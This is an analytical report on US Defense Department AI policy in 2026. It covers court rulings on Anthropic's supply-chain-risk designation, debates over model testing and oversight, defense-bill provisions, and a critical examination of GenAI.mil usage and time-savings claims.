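Judge Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond first. She also found that the company did not meet section 3252's definition of a supply-chain risk. Congress wrote that law to deal with sabotage, and nobody had shown that Anthropic was likely to sabotage anything. The law also did not let Hegseth forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with the company.

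She thought the official reasons looked like an excuse. Michael wrote his four-page risk memo one business day after Hegseth announced the result. On 4 March, the day after the formal determination, he emailed Amodei about a new contract and said "we are very close here". It is hard to see why he would want a deal with a company he considered an unacceptable threat.

Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Lin also left the department free to choose its suppliers and to lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic.

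#### The appeals ruling

ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported the second decision on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive, and that a company can pose a risk if it shapes a product in a way that denies the government some of the product's functions. Bot Mutiny quotes the majority as saying that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

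Anthropic had pointed out that it could not access a model once it was deployed. The majority answered that the company still shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and that the military cannot use models that "remain trapped in amber". This argument is better than Michael's original warning about interference during an operation, but it applies equally to every company that supplies the department with models.

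Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside nearby words such as "sabotage" and concluded that Congress meant deliberate and deceptive acts. A contractor that openly states its limits and enforces them does not fit that description. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

OpenAI could face the danger she described. Its safety software can restrict what the military does with its models, so under the majority's broad reading a future secretary might call the company a supply-chain risk. Nobody in the department has suggested doing so.

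CCIA, a technology trade group that backed Anthropic in court, calls the D.C. Circuit's ruling "a troubling precedent" for defense contractors (*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026). Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, who had filed a brief supporting the department, argued after the California decision that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates when it "reserves control over lawful military uses" (*AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, 2026).

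#### Where the rulings conflict

The two decisions do not conflict over what the laws mean. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252, because the 2018 law is broader.

The majority and Lin disagree about why the government acted. The majority noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without reprisal, and that the department moved against it only when contract negotiations failed. "The nub of this dispute was contractual", Katsas wrote, as quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Lin noted that the two bans had caused no trouble for two years, and that the punishment came the day after Amodei publicly criticized the department.

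The dates fit both explanations, because Amodei's statement of 26 February was both the company's refusal and its public criticism. Michael also gives both reasons in his memo, where he complains about terms that went "beyond what is in the law" and then about Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The refusal probably explains why the department stopped doing business with Anthropic. It explains less well why Hegseth tried to cut the company off from every military contractor, since ending the contract would have removed the unwanted terms.

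The judges also applied different tests. Once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial motive, Lin required the government to prove that it would have acted anyway. The majority required Anthropic to prove that its speech had caused the designation. Henderson did not address the question.

Under both rulings, the department may refuse to buy from a company whose terms it dislikes. After the appeals decision, it can also keep that company's product out of other contractors' work on department systems. Neither court decided whether a supplier should limit lawful military uses, or whether Claude is reliable enough for the uses Anthropic banned.

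On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to rehear the case. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch.

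## The case for testing and oversight before wider use

The court rulings did not settle how reliable Claude is. If suppliers cannot limit what the military does with their models, the government has to find out for itself what each model can safely do. Kane and Chaudhry doubt that the department can do this.

Kane and Chaudhry want much more of the military to use AI, and they describe the rules that the department cleared away as "long overdue for removal". But they object that the department went from one frontier supplier to eight without adding the staff, legal capacity and tests to check what it was buying. Kane worked for the government watchdog on Afghan reconstruction and Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, so both have a professional interest in oversight.

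### What an authorization to operate examines

An authorization to operate is a decision about cybersecurity. Before software goes onto a government network, assessors follow a federal procedure called the Risk Management Framework to check such things as who can log in, how the software protects data and whether anyone would notice an intruder. A chatbot could pass this review and still give a pilot the wrong range for an enemy missile.

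Other kinds of testing deal with that problem. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) distinguishes developmental from operational testing.

| Check | Main question |
|---|---|
| Authorization to operate | Could this software put the network or its data at risk? |
| Developmental testing | Does the product meet its technical requirements? |
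| Operational testing | Does it work with the tactics and methods of the people who will use it? |

Operational testing matters because a good model can still fail if the process around it is flawed, and testing the model alone would miss those flaws. Kane and Chaudhry write that the evidence on the strike on the Iranian school points to outdated intelligence and disconnected databases, with no sign so far of a specific AI error.

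Officials have good reason to find the authorization process too slow. *Outpaced* (2026), a study from the Georgetown University research center CSET, calls the process a major barrier between troops and the best American software. It attributes the delays to the underlying laws, how agencies govern the process and the competing incentives of the people involved, and finds that more than a decade of reform has not fixed them.

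The study quotes a former intelligence officer who believed software was the reason "a bunch of civilians had died". His team had already written fixes for known faults, but the fixes were waiting for authorization. This is one man's judgment, but it is plausible, since a review meant to keep out bad software can also delay fixes to software already in use.

Estimates of the usual delay vary. In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, Courtney (2026), a Navy lieutenant, puts it at three to six months or longer across the services. Kane and Chaudhry say a single authorization can take 12 to 18 months, and cite a mid-2026 survey in which no department decision-maker reported a wait of under six months. Gemini 3.1 Pro took only two months to reach GenAI.mil, probably because it updated an already approved product.

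Much of the review work is repeated. Hegseth wants officials to accept one another's approvals, but Kane and Chaudhry report that doing so often still means redoing the whole review. According to Courtney, Army approval of software for an office network does not cover the same software on a computer in the field.

Kane and Chaudhry would speed up this part of the process through provisional approval followed by continuous monitoring, because a model's maker may replace the version an assessor is reviewing before the paperwork is finished. But they also want a separate test of the model's abilities that can't be relaxed to meet a deadline. In their view, a model "has no business in a targeting cell" if its accuracy has never been compared with that of human analysts.

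The two sides therefore agree more than they seem to when they argue about speed. They mainly disagree about how much the department must know about a model's mistakes before people depend on it.

### Waived rules and hidden faults

Kane and Chaudhry say that the Barrier Removal Board "cannot waive its way out of a capacity problem". If the board waives a test, the testing remains undone, and any fault it would have found is still there when troops start using the system.

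In 2003, Patriot air defense batteries in Iraq shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The batteries were largely automatic, and their crews had become used to trusting them. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that operators had no way to question the sensor data when the system's assumptions failed.

Kane and Chaudhry argue that language models are riskier because they are newer and do many more things. But they acknowledge that the Patriot had been tested for decades, so the case also shows that even long testing can miss a fatal fault. The case is better evidence for testing crews and machines together in unusual conditions than for testing in general.

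Their figures on language models also need some care. On HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark, frontier models gave false answers to roughly 27 to 85 percent of short factual questions, and invented answers about things that do not exist up to 94 percent of the time. HalluLens tests what a model remembers without looking anything up, and it covered models that are now old. The results are weak evidence of how a current model performs when it answers from a document the user supplied, but they are more relevant to a model on a closed network without access to good sources.

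There is little evidence that waivers have already caused harm, and Kane and Chaudhry do not name any rule that the board has waived. They also say that the department missed its July deadline for demonstrating the pace-setting projects and has said nothing about their status. The claim that it has said nothing is too strong, given the June announcement of Agent Network.

#### Fielding as a test

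Supporters of the strategy reply that real use often tests a tool better than a laboratory can. Stanley's method of releasing a tool at about 80 percent success and improving it with users relies on this idea. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, the Pentagon's first AI chief similarly argues that testing can no longer be "one and done", and that in war some of it should happen in the units themselves. He imagined each unit having specially qualified testers.

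I find this argument convincing for software that changes every few weeks, as long as somebody records the failures and they do little damage. In targeting, failures often go unrecorded and do serious damage.

If fielding is a test, it should also produce results. The latest public accuracy figures for Maven, from the XVIII Airborne Corps in 2024, show that the system identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. These figures predate the Iran war, measure object recognition rather than language models, and don't account for checks by people on Maven's output.

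Kane and Chaudhry say nobody "inside or outside the program" knows how many of Maven's identifications during Operation Epic Fury were correct. They cannot know what classified records contain, but they are right that the department has published no newer figure.

Officials also stress that commanders remain responsible for every decision. That responsibility gives them a strong reason to be careful, but they also need to know how often the software is wrong in fog, at night or against decoys so they can judge when to double-check a recommendation.

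### Fewer people to find the faults

The department's main independent tester is the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. According to Kane and Chaudhry, Hegseth cut the office's staff roughly in half in May 2025 and gave it seven days to comply. The office has since dropped nearly 100 programs from its oversight list. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

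The AI office's Responsible AI team began writing clearer testing procedures in the spring of 2026. It then lost staff to the government's resignation offer and return-to-office order. Kane and Chaudhry conclude that nobody in the Pentagon can independently evaluate generative AI at the scale the department needs.

Independent testing matters because people who build or buy a system want it to succeed. In *The DoD's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* (2025), Schmidt, a former head of the testing office, and Guertin warn that without independent tests the United States may field systems that "look formidable on paper but falter in the fog of war". In the *War on the Rocks* version (2025), they add that faster fielding requires faster test results. Heidy Khlaaf, quoted in the AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, calls independent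 assessment a long-standing core requirement for military systems and criticizes the department for treating a model's commercial success as a recommendation.

Kane and Chaudhry go further, saying that the Pentagon relies on suppliers to assess their own products. The court record on Claude does not fit this claim well, since Anthropic neither ran nor supervised the tests. However, the cloud provider that took part in them was a contractor with a product to sell.

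Some reforms would make testing faster and better. The department's manual for testing AI requires data that the contractor did not use in training, because a model can do well on examples it has already seen. But Courtney found that each service decides how much evidence is enough. If the Air Force approves a model that predicts when aircraft engines will fail, the Navy does not have to read the Air Force's results before adapting the model for ships' turbines. A shared standard would save the remaining testers from repeating work. Schmidt and Guertin would similarly let evidence from developmental tests count toward operational ones.

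Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on 5 June 2026. One of its four pillars is "assurance", meaning that AI should be reliable, controllable and lawful. The memorandum also orders standard testing methods and a reserve corps of outside experts. According to Kane and Chaudhry, it requires the military to deploy new models within a month but does not name an office to provide assurance or direct money to that work.

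They propose that Congress fund testing centers at universities and federally funded laboratories, some of which already do classified work. The centers would compare models with human analysts on real operational data, try to trick the models with malicious instructions, and repeat the tests for each new version. They also want Hegseth to make testing capacity a pace-setting project, with its own leader and budget, so that senior officials give it the same monthly attention as the seven existing projects.

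### What the targets reward

If funding depends more on usage than on mission impact, an office could protect its budget better by persuading people to log in than by finding out whether the tool helps them. Officials can reply that people learn a tool only by using it, and that an unused tool has no impact.

Kane and Chaudhry think the incentives also eventually hurt adoption. Troops misled by a model stop trusting it and work around it, so good test results may increase long-term use more than orders to log in. They would measure their proposed project by the engineers hired and cleared, the computing power delivered, and the contracts that give the department rights to its own data. These are useful measures of capacity, but the department would also need to measure how often the models are right.

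### Models that rivals can copy

Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, raises a different objection to relying on public models. A rival can distill the public version of a model, training a cheaper one on its answers, without breaking into the Pentagon's networks. American export controls on advanced chips do less to stop this because the cheaper model needs far less computing power.

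As evidence, Elbaum cites a 2023 Stanford project that cost $600, compared with $82,000 to train Meta's Llama model. The comparison greatly exaggerates the savings, because the Stanford team started with a Llama model that Meta had already trained. The $600 paid only for teaching that model to follow instructions, using answers from an OpenAI model.

Elbaum has better evidence that the gap between American and Chinese models is narrowing. He cites a Stanford report showing that the gap between the top models on the Arena leaderboard, where people vote for the better of two answers, fell from 17 percent in 2023 to 2.7 percent. Elbaum calls distillation a major cause, but the leaderboard results can't confirm that because Chinese companies also do their own research. Voters on the public website also don't judge military tasks.

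A copied model also lacks what the military adds to the original, including secret data, connections to weapons and sensors, and trained users. Elbaum accepts that access to a frontier model is only a "necessary condition" for an advantage in war.

His remedies would make the department faster as well as more careful. He wants it to place liaison staff inside AI companies, negotiate a period of exclusive access to important new models before their public release, and adapt them quickly using fresh field data and automated safety checks. Early access could also give the department more time for testing, because the 30-day target starts only at public release. But a company would have to hold back a finished product while its competitors sold theirs, and would probably want something in return.

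Hegseth's answer to distillation is to use each advance sooner. That is fair, but it does not stop a rival from looking for weaknesses in the public version of a model. Some of the tricks that work on that version may also work on the military's copy, so the department's testers need to find them before rivals do.

### Who answers for the AI office

The renamed Super Intelligence Office now tells the public less about who runs its programs. DefenseScoop reported in August that Army Colonel Molly Solsbury was Maven's new program director. A source later told Vincent that she no longer held the post and suggested that several other senior jobs were unfilled.

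Savan Kong, who was the department's first chief experience officer, told Vincent that reorganizing is normal, but that "who runs a program like Maven isn't a minor detail". A former military official added that secrecy raises the risk that someone will misuse AI in military operations. Companies and members of Congress need to know who is responsible, so that companies can report faults and members can question the right person.

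Outsiders cannot tell whether Maven has a permanent director while the office's site lists no name. Someone may still be in charge, and the office may restore the details, since it had only just changed its name and was still rebuilding the site.

### The checks that remain

#### The 2026 defense act

Congress sets military policy each year in the National Defense Authorization Act. The act for fiscal year 2026, which Trump signed on 18 December 2025, contains nearly two dozen provisions on AI. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) analyzes the ones most important for oversight. The table also includes section 1512, which Courtney describes.

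| Section | What the department must do | Main dates |
|---|---|---|
| 1512 | Write a policy on AI cybersecurity and governance | 16 June 2026 |
| 1513 | Develop security standards for AI and apply them to contractors | Progress report by 16 June 2026 |
| 1533 | Form a team to create a standard way of assessing models | Team by 1 June 2026; method by 1 June 2027; major systems assessed by 1 January 2028 |
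| 1534 | Form a task force on "sandboxes", isolated systems where staff can try out AI safely | 1 April 2026 |
| 1535 | Form a senior committee on advanced AI | Committee by 1 April 2026; report by 31 January 2027 |
| 1061 | Tell Congress about waivers of the autonomous weapons policy | Within 30 days of each waiver |

Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the department had not set up the sandbox effort, the assessment team or a governance body, by which they probably meant the senior committee. Basumallik and colleagues wrote more cautiously that no public material showed, as of 30 June, whether the committee existed. The law does not require the department to announce it. Senator Jim Banks asked Hegseth for a briefing on the committee in March.

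Section 1533 comes closest to what Kane and Chaudhry want, but it is slow. By January 2028, a company that replaces its model every three months will have released about eight versions since the act became law. The duty to assess "major" systems covers only those with at least 500 users in the department a year. GenAI.mil and Maven easily qualify, but a targeting tool with 50 specialist users would not, even though its mistakes could be far more serious than errors in a memo.

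#### The policy on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service explains that a person might assess the situation and decide to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself. The directive therefore does not require someone to approve each shot.

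Three senior officials, including Michael, normally have to approve such a weapon before formal development begins, and a slightly different group of three must approve it again before use. The deputy secretary can waive the reviews for an "urgent military need".

The 2023 version of the directive was still in force in the summer of 2026, when House and Senate committees wrote bills based on it. If Hegseth changes it, an earlier defense act requires him to brief the defense committees within 30 days. Another act requires annual reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

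The directive is a weak check on the language models in the May agreements because it governs weapons, and a model that recommends targets to a person is not a weapon. Software like Maven can therefore influence thousands of strikes without the reviews the directive requires.

#### Audits

The GAO found in 2023 that the department had no overall guidance for its components on buying AI. Courtney argued in April 2026 that the practical problems behind that finding had persisted. Neither the GAO nor the department's inspector general appears to have published an audit of GenAI.mil or the May agreements. Auditors could learn things that outsiders cannot, such as which tests a model passed and which rules the board waived, but they usually begin work after a system is in use.

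### What the 2027 bill would add

By mid-October, the House had passed its version of the 2027 defense bill, but the Senate had approved its version only in committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). A July vote to open debate in the full Senate failed 50–46 (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). In October, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to put strong protections in the final act (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*).

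Both versions would create a system for reporting AI failures, including near misses. Under the May text in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, troops and contractors could report problems without retaliation. For certain incidents, the department would have to write a plan to fix the problem and confirm the fix was in place before anyone continued using the AI system. The department's claim that fielding is a test would have much more substance, because the reporting system would require someone to collect the results.

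The House text would also address the gap in Directive 3000.09 by giving the department a year to revise its policies to cover software that develops targets or recommends attacks, as well as autonomous weapons. Maven would almost certainly be covered. The House may have changed the details before it passed the bill.

The House text would support Hegseth's push for speed by writing into law the aim of deploying new models on shared platforms such as GenAI.mil within 30 days. It would also require security testing and a registry of each version's performance. But the annual report to Congress would cover progress toward the 30-day goal, so legislators would have to ask separately how well the models worked.

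The Senate committee concentrates on autonomous weapons. Its bill would write the directive's reviews into law, so a defense secretary could no longer abolish them alone. Operators would have to be able to intervene or stop a system, and the system would have to record how it selected targets. The bill would also forbid AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. Much of the text comes from a Democratic bill that the committee's Republican majority accepted, and it includes parts of Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). Kelly's bill would have the testing office publish reliability standards for AI in autonomous weapons.

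Other provisions respond to officials' complaints. The Senate Armed Services Committee would give all the services one standard process for security approvals and set security standards for AI agents. It would also have the department study whether reliance on AI is eroding essential military skills, and have the GAO examine how well the department protects whistleblowers. In *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, Field (2026) considers the House bill friendlier to industry and the Senate's more rigid. She notes that legislators worry the Pentagon is not using the flexible powers it already has.

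The Senate bill would require the testing office to check that autonomous weapons work as expected against an enemy who adapts. But authorization acts mostly set policy, and separate spending bills provide the money. Unless Congress rejects the proposed budget cut, the office could have more legal responsibility with a third of the funding.

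## Do the usage figures show better work?

The department's main public evidence that GenAI.mil works is how many people use it. In a letter to Hegseth on 6 July, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained that his department "pointed only to the quantity of employee AI use" to show success, and asked how it compares the accuracy of different companies' models. Her complaint was slightly too strong, because in the release she was criticizing, the department also claimed, without giving evidence, that staff were finishing many tasks in days instead of months.

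The figures show that the site is popular. At least 1.7 million people have tried it, and about half a million seem to use it almost every day. The figures don't measure whether these people work faster or better, and most of the public evidence on that is anecdotal.

### What counts as a user

Suppose 60 of an office's 100 staff have opened GenAI.mil at some point, 30 used it this week and 15 used it today. The office could truthfully report 60, 30 or 15 users. The figure of 60 can never fall, because it includes everyone who has ever logged in, even people who tried it once in December, disliked the answer and never came back.

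Most official figures seem to count everyone who has ever used the site. DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil* reported 1.1 million "unique users" on 2 February, eight weeks after the launch. A week later, the War Department's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* said only that the site had passed one million. Growth then slowed. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026) put the total at 1.2 million in late April, and the site added 600,000 people in the 21 weeks after the February count.

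Officials sometimes gave different user counts on the same day. For the 14 May hearing, Michael's written statement, *Science and Technology Posture* (2026), gave 1.4 million users, while Stanley's gave 1.2 million.

| Date | Wording | Source | What it probably counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GenAI.mil | "80,000 users using AI in the whole department" | Michael, in Rev | Users of earlier AI tools |
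| 2 February 2026 | "1.1 million unique users" | Pentagon official, in DefenseScoop | Ever used |
| 9 February | "surpassed one million unique users" | War Department | Ever used |
| 23 April | "more than 1.2 million discrete users" | DefenseScoop | Ever used |
| 1 May | "Over 1.3 million Department personnel have used the platform" | Department of War | Ever used |
| 14 May | "over 1.2 million users" | Stanley | Ever used, perhaps an older count |
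| 14 May | "over 1.4 million unique users" | Michael | Ever used |
| 12 June | "one-and-a-half-million people" who were "using AI every day" | Michael, in DefenseScoop | Ever used, despite the wording |
| 26 June | "Over 1.6 million Department personnel have used GenAI.mil" | CDAO | Ever used |
| 30 June | "1.7 million users" | Stanley, head of the CDAO | Ever used |
| 22 September | "1.7 million of our 3 million" | Mazol, in Harper | Ever used |
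| 22 September | "about half a million power users" | Mazol, in Harper | Nearly daily users |
| 24 September | "more than 2 million users in one week" | Graham | Weekly users |

No newer official count had turned up by early December 2026.

The starting figure of 80,000 users is uncertain. Michael dates it to December 2025, but Mazol, his deputy, dates it to the start of Trump's second term, 11 months earlier. Both men were describing use across the whole department before GenAI.mil existed. The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* treats the same number as the site's users at launch and says that use surged once Gemini arrived, although Gemini was available from the first day. Some of the later growth also came from people who were already using the military services' older chatbots.

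#### The "1.5 million daily users"

Michael caused the most confusion on 12 June, when he told the Hudson Institute that 1.5 million people were using AI every day. The Next Web reported "1.5 million daily users", and *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) also called them daily users. DefenseScoop covered the speech more carefully and wrote only that 1.5 million people used the site.

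The figure of 1.5 million daily users is very unlikely given the number of prompts. At the May hearing, Michael said that users had entered 69 million prompts since the launch, or about 630,000 for each working day. Even if each user entered only one prompt a day, the site could have averaged at most about 630,000 users on those days. Daily use would have had to more than double within a month to reach 1.5 million, then fall by two-thirds by September, when Mazol counted half a million people who used generative AI "pretty much every day".

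The 1.5 million figure may not refer only to GenAI.mil. Executive Gov's *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates* used it in the headline for the Pentagon's AI users in general, but gave 1.3 million for GenAI.mil.

#### The September figures

Mazol's total of 1.7 million users and the 2 million weekly users that Graham reported two days later cannot both be right, since a site cannot have more users in one week than it has ever had. Mazol's total was probably out of date. Stanley had given the same total on 30 June, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, repeated it on 1 September, the day after ChatGPT and Grok joined the site. Alternatively, the weekly figure may count some people twice, for example if the department counts the users of Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok separately and adds the results.

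If the weekly count is correct, about two-thirds of the workforce used the site that week. This would be much better evidence of regular use than any earlier total, although the week fell soon after a heavily publicized launch. A few months of weekly figures would show whether people kept using the site.

### How much people use it

In May, CDO Magazine relayed figures from Michael's office of 1.3 million users and more than 57 million prompts. That is about 44 prompts per user, or about two a week over roughly five months. Michael's higher figures from the same month, 69 million prompts and 1.4 million users, give about 49 per user, so the average is similar whichever count is right.

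An average of two prompts a week is low for a tool that Hegseth wants people to use every day, but it may describe almost nobody. Suppose that 30 percent of users, roughly Mazol's share of power users, entered 90 percent of the prompts. Over five months, those 390,000 people would have entered about 130 each, or 26 a month, and the other 910,000 about six each. A large minority would then be using the site as part of their job, while most people would have done little more than try it. The average is also calculated as if people who joined in May had been users since December.

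The number of prompts is a poor measure of work. One person may get a usable memo from a single prompt, while another enters ten because the first nine answers were wrong. The second person adds ten times as much to the total.

Users had also uploaded 6.9 million documents, about five each. Uploads are a slightly better sign of real work, because people are more likely to upload a file when they have a job to do than when they are trying out a chatbot.

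### How many agents there are

The counts of AI agents vary more than the counts of people, and they don't rise steadily over time.

| Date | Number | How officials described them | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 April | 100,000 | "built" | DefenseScoop |
| 1 May | "hundreds of thousands" | Users were "deploying" them | Department of War |
| 14 May | Over 60,000 | "deployed" through the site's Agent Factory | Stanley |
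| 14 May | 100,000 | "built" | Michael, in Rev |
| 26 June | "hundreds of thousands" | Users were "deploying" them | CDAO |
| 30 June | More than 100,000 | "custom" agents | Stanley, head of the CDAO |

Some of these figures are compatible, since staff could have built 100,000 agents and used 60,000 of them. But "hundreds of thousands" means at least 200,000, and no official has given a specific agent count that high. The closest published figure is the 870,000 agent *sessions* reported by CDO Magazine, with a session presumably being one use of an agent. Whoever wrote the release may have confused sessions with agents, though the department hasn't explained the difference.

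The number of sessions also gives a rough idea of how much work the agents do. If 100,000 agents shared 870,000 sessions, each ran an average of about nine times in the roughly two months after the tool for building them launched. With 60,000 agents the average is 14 or 15, and with 200,000 it is about four. Probably a few agents ran constantly and many ran only once or twice, while their creators tested them.

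"Deployed" could mean that someone saved an agent, shared it with colleagues or used it for real work. If a sergeant made an agent for writing award citations, tried it twice and went back to the old template, that agent would count under the loosest definition. A stricter count might include only agents that someone other than the creator had used in the past month. That number would be much smaller, but it would be better evidence of whether staff are sharing useful tools.

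### The time savings

The department's broadest claim is that staff are "cutting many tasks from months to days". It made the claim in the May release and repeated it almost word for word in the June notice about GAMECHANGER. Both times, it did not name a task or say who had timed the work.

The June notice also credits GAMECHANGER, the older policy search engine, with often cutting research time "from months down to hours". If that is true, the department had achieved some of its largest time savings before GenAI.mil opened.

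#### The report to Congress

Michael's best-known example is a report to Congress that would take 200 hours of staff time without AI and five hours with it. He gave this as the kind of thing users say, and did not name the report or the office. He also spoke of having the AI "draft" the report, but someone still has to collect the data, check the draft against the sources and get it approved.

Suppose the 200 hours consist of 60 for collecting data, 80 for writing and 60 for checking and approval. If AI cuts the writing to five hours, the whole report takes 125 hours. That 37.5 percent saving would be excellent, but it is much smaller than the 97.5 percent in Michael's example. Checking could also take longer, because the checker did not write the AI draft and has to trace every number.

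Even if the example is accurate, savings on this scale wouldn't transform the department. Hale puts the number of reports to Congress in 2020 at about 1,400. Saving 195 hours on each would free 273,000 hours a year, the work of about 130 full-time staff in a workforce of 3 million. Hale also relays Michael's complaint that few people read some of these reports. If so, the more important question is whether those reports should be written at all. Congress could save the full 200 hours on each by dropping the requirement.

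Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary in Michael's directorate, told a similar story in April. An understaffed team owed Congress a report, and he told them to use GenAI.mil and do their best. About a week later, they said it was the best report they had written in five years. They may have been right, but the congressional staff who received the report would have been better judges of it than the team that wrote it. Glassman did not say which report it was.

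He also doubted that there would be "cold, hard metrics" for all the gains, and compared the problem to measuring what offices gained by replacing typewriters with computers. He has a point about the total, since nobody can add up every minute that 3 million people save. But an office could easily have timed how long it took to type and correct a ten-page letter on each machine, and the department could do the same for a few common tasks.

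#### The corps order and the task force

The XVIII Airborne Corps's operations order, which nine writers finished in six weeks, is the department's best example. It names the unit and the product and gives times for the old and new processes, with the new one roughly four to six times faster. However, Michael's statement does not compare the quality of the orders or give the size of the earlier writing team. The order was also for an exercise, so it was not used in combat.

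GenAI.mil may not be solely responsible for the result. The CDAO has a task force that sends technical experts to work inside units. In July, its members taught Pacific Fleet sailors in Hawaii to build agents. *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) lists the XVIII Airborne Corps and the 82nd Airborne Division among the units it has helped. If the task force helped with the order, the result supports Stanley's method of putting engineers beside users more than it supports giving everyone a login.

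Units that describe their work in more detail tend to make smaller claims. Staff officers of a 101st Airborne Division brigade wrote for the Modern War Institute about an exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana. They talked through their plan for 20 minutes while software transcribed the conversation, and half an hour later an AI tool had turned the transcript into a first draft of the brigade's order. The officers had already done the thinking, so the tool only had to format their plan as an order. They do not identify the tool as GenAI.mil.

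The Army's doctrine writers, who produce its manuals, also make modest claims about AI. Task & Purpose reports that they use it to generate ideas, edit grammar and analyze reports from exercises, and that they have moved from CamoGPT to the commercial models on GenAI.mil. According to the U.S. Army's *Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force*, the changes so far "have been small" but add up. One tool searches hundreds of texts for historical examples, which could once take a new writer days. The writers built it themselves, so it is not a result of GenAI.mil either.

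### What users say

A week after the launch, service members and officials gave DefenseScoop very different accounts of the site (*The era of GenAI.mil is here*). An infantry corporal had used it to write his company's standard procedures. He gave the model an outline, told it what he wanted, and found that it covered things he hadn't considered. A senior Army official thought Gemini was among the best models the Army had received.

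Others were less impressed. A reservist who used the site for 60-day training plans found the results acceptable, but said they lacked military terms and contained some "AI slop" (generic filler). One defense official said people were "furious" because the site could do less than NIPRGPT, which the Air Force was about to close. The same official worried that Gemini drew on stored web pages by default and that untrained users would not know to turn this off. A senior enlisted leader in the Air Force refused to use the site until somebody explained which tasks it was for.

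The complaint about training was fair, and the department has partly answered it. Michael said in June that 50,000 people had signed up for courses and that there was a waiting list. That was only about 3 percent of the people who had used the site.

By September 2026 the complaints had changed. One official told Vincent that a paid Claude account at home could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official could not connect GenAI.mil to other software or an email inbox, and could not build agents. The last complaint is odd because Agent Designer had been available for six months. The official may have meant agents that can act in other programs, which is how many people outside government now use the word.

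The twelvefold difference is hard to take literally, because the official was comparing different models on different computers, perhaps doing different work, and nobody timed it. But the explanation is plausible. An assistant that can read a calendar, search an inbox and file the result saves many more steps than one that relies on the user to paste in text. If the lack of such access is the main problem, adding more models to the site won't solve it.

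Another official, much keener on the technology, told staff to run every product through AI at least once before bringing it in. The aim was to make them learn, and it may well work. But everyone on that team will count in the usage figures that help decide funding, including anyone who pastes in a finished memo, ignores the reply and submits the original.

### What controlled studies have found

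No published experiment tests GenAI.mil, but researchers have tested similar tools in other offices. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe, Immorlica and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest match, a six-month trial of Microsoft's Copilot, which adds a language model to email, documents and meetings. The trial covered 7,137 workers at 66 companies. The researchers chose at random who got the tool and used records from the software instead of asking people how much time they had saved. In the second half of the trial, workers who used Copilot spent two fewer hours a week on email. The researchers did not detect a change in the amount or kind of other work people did.

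Two hours is about 5 percent of a 40-hour week, which is useful but much less than a cut from "months to days". Most of the researchers worked for Microsoft, so they had no obvious reason to understate the benefit.

Larger gains are possible on a single well-defined task. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi, Lifshitz and colleagues (2025) had 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble develop product ideas, alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Individuals with AI produced proposals about as good as those from pairs without it, and took about 16 percent less time than individuals without it. This somewhat supports the idea that nine writers with AI could do the work of a larger team, although a product proposal is much shorter than a corps order and has fewer facts to get wrong.

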